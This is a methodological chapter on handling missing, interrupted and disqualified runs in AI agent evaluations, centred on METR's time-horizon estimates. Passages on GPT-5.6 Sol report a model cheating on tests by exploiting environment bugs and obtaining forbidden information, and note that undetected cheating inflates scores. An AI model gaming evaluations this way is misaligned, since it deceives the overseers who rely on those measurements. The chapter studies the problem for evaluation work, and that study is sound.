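The best evidence on how time limits affect agents comes from Buchanan and colleagues, who tested 19 combinations of model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1, their repaired version of the benchmark. Timeouts made up 68% of failures in Claude Code and 18% in Gemini CLI, but these harnesses ran different models, so the difference may not be due to the harness. Timeouts were most common for the weakest combinations, including the small open model Qwen 3.5 9B.

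Buchanan and colleagues extended the time limits up to 32-fold for some of the systems, while still letting agents stop as soon as they finished. The extra time closed most of GPT 5.4's 20-point gap between Codex CLI and Terminus-2, the benchmark's own harness. For GPT 5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 had mainly made the models slower, not less able to solve the tasks.

At the longest time limit, few runs still timed out except those of the small Qwen models, but every system tested had tasks it never solved. A timeout on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the agent could not do the task, and it doesn't show that the agent was about to succeed.

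These results don't provide a success rate for runs that stop early elsewhere. The 11.8% pass rate among timed-out runs counts only work that already passed at the deadline, not work that would have passed with more time. An outage can also stop a run in its first few minutes, when the agent has done little work and has most of its time left. The figure doesn't cover crashes, because Buchanan and colleagues excluded runs with infrastructure errors from their analysis of failures.

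Extra time may also matter much less on other tasks. In *AgentTime*, the longest working time requested was typically 16 times the shortest, but scores rose on only 23–25% of tasks and stayed the same on nearly two-thirds. Some of the changes were probably due to chance, because each agent attempted each task only once per requested duration. Extra time could still make a large difference on individual tasks. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

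The two studies are compatible because they gave extra time to agents in different situations. In *AgentTime*, agents had no tight cutoff and could finish the task even when the request was short, so a longer request often gave them time they didn't need. The longer limits on Terminal-Bench helped agents that the standard limits had cut off while they were still working. An evaluator with interrupted runs should therefore check the logs to see whether each agent was still improving its solution when the run stopped.

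## Disqualified runs and time-horizon estimates

A run's score can also be unusable because the agent cheated. The scoring code may record a pass even though the agent never solved the task, and the result the agent would have achieved within the rules is missing. As with a timeout, an evaluator can count the run as a failure when measuring how often the agent solves tasks legitimately, but not when measuring what it is able to do, because agents may cheat on tasks they could have solved.

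In June 2026, evaluators could not produce a usable estimate of a leading model's time horizon because of cheating. A system with a two-hour time horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a research nonprofit, developed the measure and publishes the best-known estimates.

### Fitting the curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and uses their times to set each task's length. The agent then makes six runs at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is a task's human completion time, x = log₂ t, and p is the agent's chance of success, the curve is

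ln[p / (1 − p)] = a − b·x

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which falls by b each time the task length doubles. At a 50% chance of success it is zero, so the horizon h satisfies

log₂ h = a / b

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, with (a − ln 4)/b in place of a/b.

An AI system with a two-hour time horizon may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others, rather than succeeding half the time at each. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. When one system ran the same task repeatedly, every run had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about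 60% expected if the runs were independent. Losing all six runs at one task therefore removes much more information than losing one run at each of six tasks.

METR's confidence intervals account for some of this uncertainty. To compute them, METR resamples groups of similar tasks, then tasks within each group, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. The intervals show how much the horizon depends on the choice of tasks and on luck, but they don't include uncertainty about whether each run was scored correctly.

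### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model, on its standard suite. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run in the same harness. In some runs the model exploited bugs in the test environment, and in others it used methods that the task ruled out, such as obtaining information it was not supposed to see.

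METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The first figure is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the last is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out. Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours, so whether OpenAI's model ranks above Anthropic's could depend on how METR treated the cheating.

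METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The lowest assumes the model would have failed every task on which it cheated, so it is too low if the model sometimes cheated only because cheating was quicker. The highest gives full credit for work the model never did, and is far above the range the suite can measure.

Because the curve already accounts for task length, dropping the cheating runs amounts to assuming that their outcomes are missing at random given length. Dropping them also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. This is the positivity problem again, and it helps explain why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

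METR still reached a conclusion about risk by using the model's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and so would not fully automate AI research or meet OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. If undetected cheating had inflated the other benchmark scores, the model would be weaker than it looked, which would support the same conclusion. The trend is weaker evidence, because evaluators most need to detect a model that breaks from it.

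METR's estimates also depend on finding the cheating. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, METR's staff flag others, and several people review them before changing any scores. A run with undetected cheating still counts as a success. According to METR, how often a model cheats may depend on the harness's prompts and the wording of the task. An evaluator could therefore fix the flaws, clarify the rules and rerun the affected tasks. The new results would be valid, but they would describe the model under the new instructions. To compare several models, the evaluator would need to rerun the others under the same conditions.

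### When a success lowers the horizon

With a simple average, counting every missing outcome as a failure and then as a success gives the lowest and highest possible scores. This isn't true of a time horizon, because a success on a short task can lower it.

Suppose an agent makes 20 runs on 15-minute tasks and 20 on four-hour tasks. Two runs in each group are disqualified for cheating. Of the valid runs, 17 short ones and 12 long ones pass. With only two task lengths, the logistic curve passes exactly through the two success rates, so the horizon is easy to check with a calculator.

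| Disqualified short runs | Disqualified long runs | Success rates, short and long | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | Failures | 85% and 60% | 9.3 hours |
| Successes | Successes | 95% and 70% | 12.3 hours |
| Dropped | Dropped | 94% and 67% | 9.8 hours |
| Successes | Failures | 95% and 60% | 6.2 hours |
| Failures | Successes | 85% and 70% | 56 hours |

From the first two rows, the horizon appears to be between 9 and 12 hours, but it could be anywhere from 6 to 56. If the agent does better only on short tasks, its success rate falls more steeply with task length and reaches 50% sooner, which lowers the horizon. If it does better only on long tasks, its success rate falls more gradually and reaches 50% much later.

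A formula shows when this happens. In a fit without regularization (a penalty that pulls the slope toward zero), turning one failure at log length x into a success changes the log horizon by approximately

(w / b) × [1/W + (log₂ h − c)(x − c) / V]

Here w is the weight the evaluator gives the run. The other quantities use each run's weight multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the run's fitted chance of success. W is the sum of these products, c is the average of x weighted by them, and V is the sum of the squared distances of x from c, weighted the same way. Runs count most where the curve is close to 50% and least where success or failure is nearly certain.

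The first term in the brackets is always positive, because a success raises the whole curve. The second reflects the change in slope. It is negative when the task is shorter than the weighted average and the horizon is longer, and it outweighs the first term when

(log₂ h − c)(c − x) > V / W

So a success lowers the horizon if the task is short enough and the horizon is far enough above c. This can easily happen with the strongest systems, whose horizons are near or beyond the longest tasks in the suite.

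The first row of the table provides a check. Measure length in doublings from 15 minutes, so that short tasks have x = 0 and long tasks have x = 4. If every run has a weight of 1:

- the slope b is 0.332 and log₂ h is 5.22
- W is 20 × 0.85 × 0.15 + 20 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 7.35
- c is 2.61 and V is 26.6
- for a short run, the brackets contain 0.136 − 0.256 = −0.120

Dividing by b gives a predicted fall of 0.36 doublings, from 9.3 hours to 7.3. Refitting the curve with 18 short successes instead of 17 gives 7.5 hours. For a long run, the formula predicts a rise of 0.82 doublings. Refitting gives a rise of 1.00, to 18.6 hours. The formula is approximate because a single run has a large effect in a data set this small, but it correctly predicts the direction of both changes.

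METR has seen the same effect in real data. In a March note on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. This lowered the model's horizon from 12 hours to 9 but almost doubled its 80% horizon, to more than 2 hours. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve too flat.

A system's 80% horizon can also fall when the system gets better at tasks near its 20% horizon, because the curve's two parameters are too few to fit its top and bottom separately (METR, January 2026).

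### Searching for the true range

METR's figures of 11.3 hours and over 270 hours are results under two particular assumptions, and other assumptions could give horizons outside that range. For example, if any of the disqualified runs were on very short tasks, counting those runs as successes and the other disqualified runs as failures could give a horizon below 11.3 hours.

Evaluators don't need to try every combination of outcomes. The expression in brackets is a straight line in x, so it changes sign at most at one task length. The evaluator can choose a cutoff length, count disqualified runs on shorter tasks as successes and those on longer tasks as failures, and refit the curve. Repeating this for every cutoff, and then with successes and failures swapped, should find the lowest and highest horizons or come very close. For 40 disqualified runs on tasks of different lengths, this takes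 80 fits instead of about a trillion. There may be no highest horizon. If some combination has the agent doing equally well on short and long tasks, the curve is flat and never reaches 50%.

Fixing the slope b avoids the problem because the horizon then depends only on the weighted number of successes. Each additional success raises the horizon, so the all-failure and all-success fits are true bounds. In the two-length example, if other systems' results suggest a slope of 0.45, the range is about 6–16 hours instead of 6–56.

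Some evidence supports using a common slope. METR fitted its usual model and several alternatives without a group of similar tasks, then used each model to predict the results for that group. A version with the same slope for every AI system made the best predictions. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that it generally beat METR's usual model. However, a system that cheats heavily may have an unusual slope, which would make the narrower range wrong. If the evaluator estimates the common slope from all systems, the disqualified runs also affect it slightly, so the two extreme fits are no longer exact bounds.

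The formula assumes no regularization, and METR's usual fit comes close to that. Until March 3, 2026, the fit included a penalty that made the curves too flat. Correcting this mistake lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

### Missing human times

The human completion times on the horizontal axis also have gaps. METR typically has about four people attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of n values). Nguyen and Fithian report that METR could not get valid times this way for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's value instead.

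Leaving out failed human attempts is a complete-case analysis. Suppose two engineers finish a task in 2 and 8 hours, and two others give up after 8 hours. The geometric mean of the successful times is 4 hours. If the two who gave up would each have needed at least 8 hours, the geometric mean for all four is at least 5.7 hours, with no upper limit. Their times are censored in the same way as those of an interrupted agent. Ignoring them underestimates the task's length, and therefore the ability of an agent that completes it.

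*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data in November to measure this effect. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would have moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

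The doubling time is stable because many errors affect all horizons alike. If every task takes people 40% longer than METR recorded, every system's horizon is 40% longer and the growth rate is the same. Only errors that vary with task length can change it. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by giving harder tasks to stronger people, though the available data can't test this. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for short tasks. Correcting them would lengthen the horizons of recent systems more than those of older ones, so progress would have been faster than the published trend.

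Random errors in the human times have the opposite effect for the strongest systems. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and 80% of experts' estimates are within a factor of 4. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks with the longest recorded times, which inflates horizons near the top of the suite's range.

METR estimated the size of this effect by adding extra noise to the task lengths, observing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This suggested that the leading models' true horizons were about 30% lower than estimated, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%. In a simpler check, treating every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task lowered recent horizon estimates by 10–15%.

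A 30% reduction would roughly cancel the increase from counting failed attempts, but this is unreliable because the two analyses make different assumptions and the errors could be larger for some systems than others. METR also thinks its recorded times are probably too long for an expert in their usual job, since the people it hires start with little knowledge of the project. Comparing AI agents with experienced employees therefore requires shorter task lengths than comparing them with new contractors.

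### Too few long tasks

Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take people 16 hours or more, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports, and none takes more than 30 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When a system can do most of the suite, the data give little information about the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, so the estimate depends much more on the assumed shape of the curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable alternatives to METR's curve lowered the 12-hour estimate by up to 35%.

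*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. That model's results were not in dispute over cheating, so the width shows how little the task suite could establish about a strong system even without that problem. Cotra, who works at METR, also notes that the longest tasks are more likely to have human completion times that are guesses.

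Losing a few tasks can substantially change a time-horizon estimate. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and METR recalculated models' time horizons without them. Most changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The model had done especially well on a handful of long public tasks about machine-learning research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorized them. If disqualified runs had removed the public tasks from the estimate, it would have fallen by the same 40%, even though those tasks are a small share of the suite.

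METR updated its measurements in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results on public models' ability to help with AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. The longer tasks should make it easier to tell strong systems apart, and a few disqualified runs should matter less if several tasks have similar lengths.

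Even with longer tasks, time-horizon estimates still depend on human times, which are harder to measure when each attempt could take weeks. The logistic curve also may not fit longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI systems rose steadily with task length in the original suite, except that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard. They see no reason to assume that the steady rise will continue beyond the existing tasks. If difficulty leveled off again among longer tasks, a large jump in the time horizon would represent only a small gain in ability.

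Some of the new tasks also need human judgment to score. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. Evaluators need to record missing and disputed grades on such tasks as carefully as they record crashed runs, because a run may finish normally and still have no agreed result.

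## Lost access, untested task groups and withheld evidence

When METR dropped GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs, it had no data left on several long tasks. Other evaluations lose a whole group of tasks because access ends or because the money runs out before the expensive tasks start. Losing a whole group is worse than losing the same number of scattered runs, because no remaining runs are similar enough to the missing ones to stand in for them.

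### No long task scored

Suppose the evaluator loses access in the invented evaluation before scoring any of the 20 long tasks. The system has passed 34 of 38 scored short runs and 18 of 32 scored medium runs, which makes 52 passes, 18 failures and 30 missing outcomes. The worst-case range is 52–82%. The complete-case score is 52 out of 70, or 74.3%, but it covers only short and medium tasks.

The worst-case range would be just as wide if the 30 gaps were scattered across all three groups. But with scattered gaps, an evaluator who assumed that outcomes were missing at random given length would get a single number. Here the same assumption gives 35.8 expected passes on short tasks and 22.5 on medium ones, but no estimate for long tasks, because positivity fails there. The long tasks could add anywhere from 0 to 20 passes, so the range is 58.3–78.3%.

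To narrow the range further, the evaluator has to assume something about how the long tasks relate to the others. One modest assumption is that long tasks are no easier for the system than medium ones. The system would then pass at most 18/32 of the long tasks, or 11.25 of the 20.

| Assumptions | Range |
|---|---|
| None | 52–82% |
| Long tasks are no easier than medium ones | 52–75% |
| Missing at random within the short and medium groups | 58.3–78.3% |
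| Both | 58.3–69.5% |

With both assumptions, the whole range is below the complete-case score. The assumption about difficulty is plausible, since the system did much worse on medium tasks than on short ones, and Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are generally harder for AI systems. It could be wrong if the long tasks take people a long time for reasons that hardly slow an AI system, such as having a lot to read.

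We can get a single number by making the stronger assumption that the system's odds of success fall by the same factor from medium to long tasks as they did from short to medium ones. The odds fell from 8.5 on short tasks to 1.3 on medium ones, so the system would pass 16% of the long tasks and 61.5% of the schedule. That is close to the earlier estimate of 62.3%, which used ten scored long runs, but the short and medium results alone could not have shown that the trend would continue.

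A few long runs would be better evidence. Suppose the evaluator has time for five long tasks, chooses them at random, and the model passes one. A 95% confidence interval for the number of passes on all 20 long tasks goes from 1 to 13, which puts the overall score at about 59–71% if the other two groups' estimates are exact. This is almost as narrow as the range in the last row of the table, and it doesn't require an assumption about how hard long tasks are. Evaluators who might lose access should therefore run tasks in random order, or start with a few from every group.

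### When systems attempted different groups

*What Does an Evaluation License?* (Qin and Tong, 2026) re-examines results from AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. The score is the share of attacks that succeed, so lower is better. Gemini 2.0 Flash faced 949 attacks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini faced only 629 of them.

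Gemini's attack success rate is 20.8% on the 629 shared attacks and 14.1% on all 949, which implies that 131 of the shared attacks succeeded but only 3 of the other 320. Using every available run for each model makes Gemini look safer relative to the other models, because only Gemini's average includes those 320 attacks.

| Model | Successful attacks out of the shared 629 | Range for all 949 |
|---|---|---|
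| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 0.7–34.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 131 | 14.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 171 | 18.0–51.7% |

Gemini did better than GPT-4o mini on the full set, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. Claude's lead over Gemini is not certain, but Claude would have lost it only if at least 128 of the 320 attacks not tried on it had succeeded, and only 7 of the 629 that were tried did.

### Groups that are missing because of what the study measures

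METR's (2026) study of how much AI speeds up programmers is probably missing data on the people who use AI most. METR thinks the main reason is that developers now expect more benefit from AI, which affects who takes part and which tasks they submit. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. This selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias in the average. But the missing group may be the most interesting, and METR expects the problem to grow as AI improves.

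Some groups of tasks are never scheduled for testing. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks favor tasks that are cheap to run and easy to grade automatically, so they leave out long, messy real-world projects. The researchers asked an agent to build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, and the project cost about $1,000.

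One success proves that a system can do a task of this kind at least once, but it barely narrows the range of possible pass rates for the group. If the evaluator in the invented example had scored only one long run, and it had passed, the pass rate for the 20 long tasks could still be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

### Predicting a missing group from other scores

Other systems may already have results on the tasks that the new system never attempted. Latent-factor models use those results to predict the missing ones. They extend the item response models described earlier by giving each system several abilities instead of one. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Discovery*, a textbook chapter on finding out what a set of test items measures, the chance that system i passes task j is

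P(Y_ij = 1) = σ(U_i · V_j + Z_j)

where U_i is the list of the system's abilities, V_j shows how much the task depends on each one, Z_j is the task's easiness, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Software chooses the values that best fit the known results. To predict a missing result, it combines abilities learned from the system's other tasks with task properties learned from other systems.

This works only if the scored tasks reveal every ability that the missing tasks need. Suppose short and medium tasks need only coding skill, while long tasks also need the ability to follow a plan for hours. Results from other systems can show that long tasks need both. But the new system's planning ability, u, has no effect on its short and medium results, so every value of u fits them equally well. If its coding skill is 1, and a long task has an easiness of −1 and depends equally on both abilities, its chance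 of passing is

σ(1 + u − 1) = σ(u)

which is 12% if u = −2 and 88% if u = 2. The software will still make a prediction, but it may depend on little more than the value of u that the software started from. If no system has attempted the long tasks, their easiness and the abilities they need are unknown too.

### Why random gaps are too easy a test

Researchers usually check these models by hiding some known results and predicting them. The Stanford chapter compares several ways to choose what to hide:

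| Hidden results | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| A random 20% of individual results | Filling scattered gaps |
| A random 20% of systems | Predicting new systems |
| Systems of a different size from those used to fit the model | Predicting unfamiliar systems |
| A random 20% of tasks | Predicting new tasks |
| Whole benchmarks | Predicting tasks from another domain |
| A block of held-out systems and held-out tasks | Predicting new systems on new tasks |
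| Systems released after a cutoff date | Predicting later systems |

When the hidden results are scattered at random, factor models typically reach an AUC of 92–97%. The AUC is the chance that a factor model assigns a higher probability of passing to a randomly chosen pass than to a randomly chosen failure.

That figure doesn't show how well a model would predict a missing block of results. If an experimenter hides a random 20% of a system's results on 100 tasks, 20 of which are long, about 16 of the long-task results remain visible, which is enough to estimate the system's performance on long tasks. The chance that all 20 would be hidden is about 1 in 95 trillion, so the experiment never tests prediction when an evaluator has lost the whole group.

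Some of the harder tests also give the model some results from the held-out systems or tasks. The Stanford AIMS Lab code leaves a random 30% of these results visible, because the model needs some data to estimate a new system's abilities or a new task's properties. An evaluator with no results on long tasks doesn't have such a sample.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee an accurate success rate either, because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Suppose the AI system would pass 4 of the 20 long tasks, and the predictive model gives those four a 90% chance and the other 16 a 60% chance. The predictive model's AUC is 100%, but it predicts 13.2 passes instead of 4.

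Huang and Gu (2026), in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, give a rigorous method for calculating confidence bands for missing entries scattered across a table of results, even when most of the table is empty, and apply it to language models. Their proofs assume that every entry has the same chance of being observed, independently of the others. That assumption fails when an evaluator never reached a whole group of tasks.

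A better test hides the same kind of results that are missing for the new system. The evaluator takes earlier systems with complete results, hides all the long-task results of the most recent ones, and compares the predicted success rates on those tasks with the actual rates. If the errors are nearly always within 10 points, it is reasonable to allow 10 points in either direction for the new system's long tasks, or 2 points on the whole schedule. The prediction is least reliable if the new system is the first to do well on long tasks, because the earlier results include no example of that.

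### When the developer controls access

A model's developer has a stake in the result of an evaluation, and often decides how long outsiders can test the model and what information they see. METR (2026) published a preliminary assessment in September of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to the model, including its reasoning. METR ran a few of its own tests, including an open-ended research task and a contest to train a small language model quickly. But it relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks.

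A short testing window can have much the same effect as losing access midway. Testers who know they have ten days leave out tasks that would take longer to set up or run. Because those tasks are never scheduled, none of their outcomes count as missing, and the worst-case range has zero width. A list of the tasks testers would have run with more time would show readers the gap.

A developer may also give access to only some of its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. Mowshowitz says that more recent internal models make this argument untenable and raise the estimated speedup from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. The unreleased models differed from the public ones in the respect that people wanted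 to measure.

Selective publication has a similar effect. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests and publishes 12 scores, with an average of 80% and a minimum of 70%. The average over all 20 could be anywhere from 48% to 88%. If the developer published its 12 best scores, none of the others can be above 70%, and the upper end falls to 76%. Outsiders can calculate these limits only if they know that there were 20 tests, and often they don't.

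### What silence can show

There is an argument for treating every unpublished score as a bad one. If publishing costs nothing and everyone knows a score exists, developers with excellent scores will publish them. Readers will then assume that the remaining scores are mediocre or worse, so developers with better scores than that have a reason to publish too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the worst scores are left unpublished.

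A score may be missing because the test was too expensive to run, or because publishing the score could reveal trade secrets or help someone misuse the model. An unpublished coding score is more likely to be low, but an unpublished score is more likely to be high on a test of dangerous skills, where a high score is the bad result.

How much a reader can infer depends on how often the developer would withhold each kind of result:

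odds of a bad result, given silence = prior odds × P(silence | bad result) / P(silence | good result)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a result was bad, then learns that the developer didn't publish it. If the developer withholds 90% of bad results and 10% of good ones, the chance rises to 69%. If it withholds 60% of good results instead, because of confidentiality, the chance rises to only 27%. If it never publishes this kind of result, the chance stays at 20%. A missing result is therefore most suspicious when the developer usually publishes that kind of result, such as a score on a benchmark that it reported for its last five models.

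Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. These reasons could apply equally to good and bad news, but outsiders can't check whether they do. Anthropic's answer is to give independent evaluators deep access and let them publish their evidence and conclusions.

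### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

The clearest test of this approach so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR forecasts, interviews with staff, and data on training, computing power and internal models' benchmark scores. Mowshowitz reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR also found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

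Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from speeding up its competitors. The redacted material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to take the finding that there are none largely on trust.

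METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. It published a table listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and described other important redactions where they occurred in the text. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information. These disclosures show which conclusions rest on METR's judgment of hidden evidence, but they don't let a reader check those conclusions.

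The redacted evidence did not necessarily all point the same way. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting at a stronger case than it could publish, and notes that the public information alone could suggest a smaller speedup.

Anthropic's risk report shows how much a public summary can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version from August said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Readers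 of the public version would have ruled out speedups that Anthropic still considered plausible.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Developers have had different powers over METR's reports:

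| Subject | Developer's power over the text | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | Review before publication | METR removed some details |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Review and edit | METR approved the final text |
| Anthropic's report on misalignment risk (October 2026) | Veto or redact | No redactions and only minor changes |
| Acceleration at Anthropic (November 2026) | Redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

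Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions for GPT-5, which included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and confirmed that none had affected the conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic had made no redactions. That is reassuring about their review, but a developer with a right of veto could block a review completely. Readers might then never learn that it existed, and the published reviews would look more favorable than the full set.

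In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that trusted evaluators can replace public evidence. An auditor can check a company's accounts in private because accounting has settled rules. Cotra argues that the study of how humans might lose control of AI has no settled methods, and that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments. Anthropic's approach at least lets somebody outside the company see the sensitive evidence. But if experts would disagree about what the evidence means, as METR's remarks suggest, one evaluator's conclusion is a poor substitute for letting several groups examine the evidence.

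Private evidence can also be weak. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including an internal survey of model use. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the survey results were little evidence of the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and how its questions were framed.

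### Published claims that nobody can reconstruct

Evidence is often lost without anyone trying to hide it. Qin and Tong examined a fixed version of Inspect Evals, a large public collection of evaluations for UK AISI's Inspect software. They identified 124 evaluations that met their criteria and tried to reconstruct a published claim from each one, such as which of several models did best. The public evidence was not sufficient for 110 of them.

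Ten of the evaluations were a random sample that they studied in more detail, and seven of those failed. The reasons for the other 103 failures were:

| First thing missing | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| A reliable link between the claim and particular versions of the source material or results | 47 |
| Results for several systems on the same tasks | 35 |
| The decisions of the AI model that did the grading | 9 |
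| Something else, such as a rule for missing outcomes | 12 |

Most of these evaluations still had their tasks and scoring code, so someone could run them again. But as Qin and Tong point out, a new run is a different test, because the model, the grader or the software may have changed. It can't show whether the original claim was correct.

The missing evidence would sometimes fit in a small file. MMIU, which tests how well models understand sets of images, has a dataset of about 25.5 gigabytes, but a file with each model's answers would be enough to recalculate the scores. Agent Bench would require more. An evaluator would have to save the state of the computer after the agent finishes, or a sufficiently detailed description of it, because the scoring code inspects that state.

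The census doesn't show that 110 evaluations are faulty. Qin and Tong searched the collection and the papers, documentation and other material it links to, so the missing records may exist elsewhere, including in private storage. They also warn against treating 110 out of 124 as an estimate for AI evaluations in general.

One of the failures was an interrupted run on GDM InterCode CTF, a set of 78 cybersecurity tasks in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text. The public documentation gives overall scores for two models and reports that a run with a third, Gemini, stopped after 42 tasks. Qin and Tong wanted to know which of the three had the highest success rate, but found no task-by-task results for any of them.

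They left the other 36 results blank because counting them as zero would record failures that no one had observed, and dropping them would change the set of tasks. They also ruled out using a new run as a replacement.

Those are good reasons not to report a single number, but bounds are still possible. If Gemini's 42 results were public and 21 were passes, its score on the full set would be between 27% and 73%, and the evaluator could check whether either of the other models scored outside that range. Without those results, its score could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The evaluator might also be able to tell from the logs whether the tasks ran in random order. If they did, the 42 completed tasks would be a fair sample of all 78.

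## Acting on a range and reporting it

Developers and regulators often tie a decision to a threshold, such as requiring stronger safeguards if a system can do more than a certain amount of some dangerous work. A range of scores is enough to decide when the whole range is on one side of the threshold. Suppose the 100 tasks in the invented evaluation measure a dangerous skill. The table compares three possible thresholds with the 54–74% range for the scheduled runs and with the 45.8–81.2% interval for tasks in general, which also allows for sampling error.

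| Threshold | This schedule | Tasks in general |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Passed | Undecided |
| 70% | Undecided | Undecided |
| 80% | Not reached | Undecided |

With 10,000 tasks and the same share of losses, the interval for tasks in general narrows to 53.2–74.7%, so the evaluator can again reach a conclusion about the 50% and 80% thresholds. The 70% threshold stays undecided however many tasks the evaluator adds.

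The column for tasks in general is usually the one that matters for safety, because a threshold for a dangerous skill is about what the system could do in the world. That is closer to what NIST calls generalized accuracy. A report that compares only the 54–74% range with the threshold will look more conclusive than it should.

### Which end of the range matters

An evaluator needs a high lower bound to show that a system can do some kind of work, and a low upper bound to show that it is safe because it can't. Each end of the 45.8–81.2% interval is also a one-sided 95% limit, so an evaluator making only one of these claims can ignore the other end.

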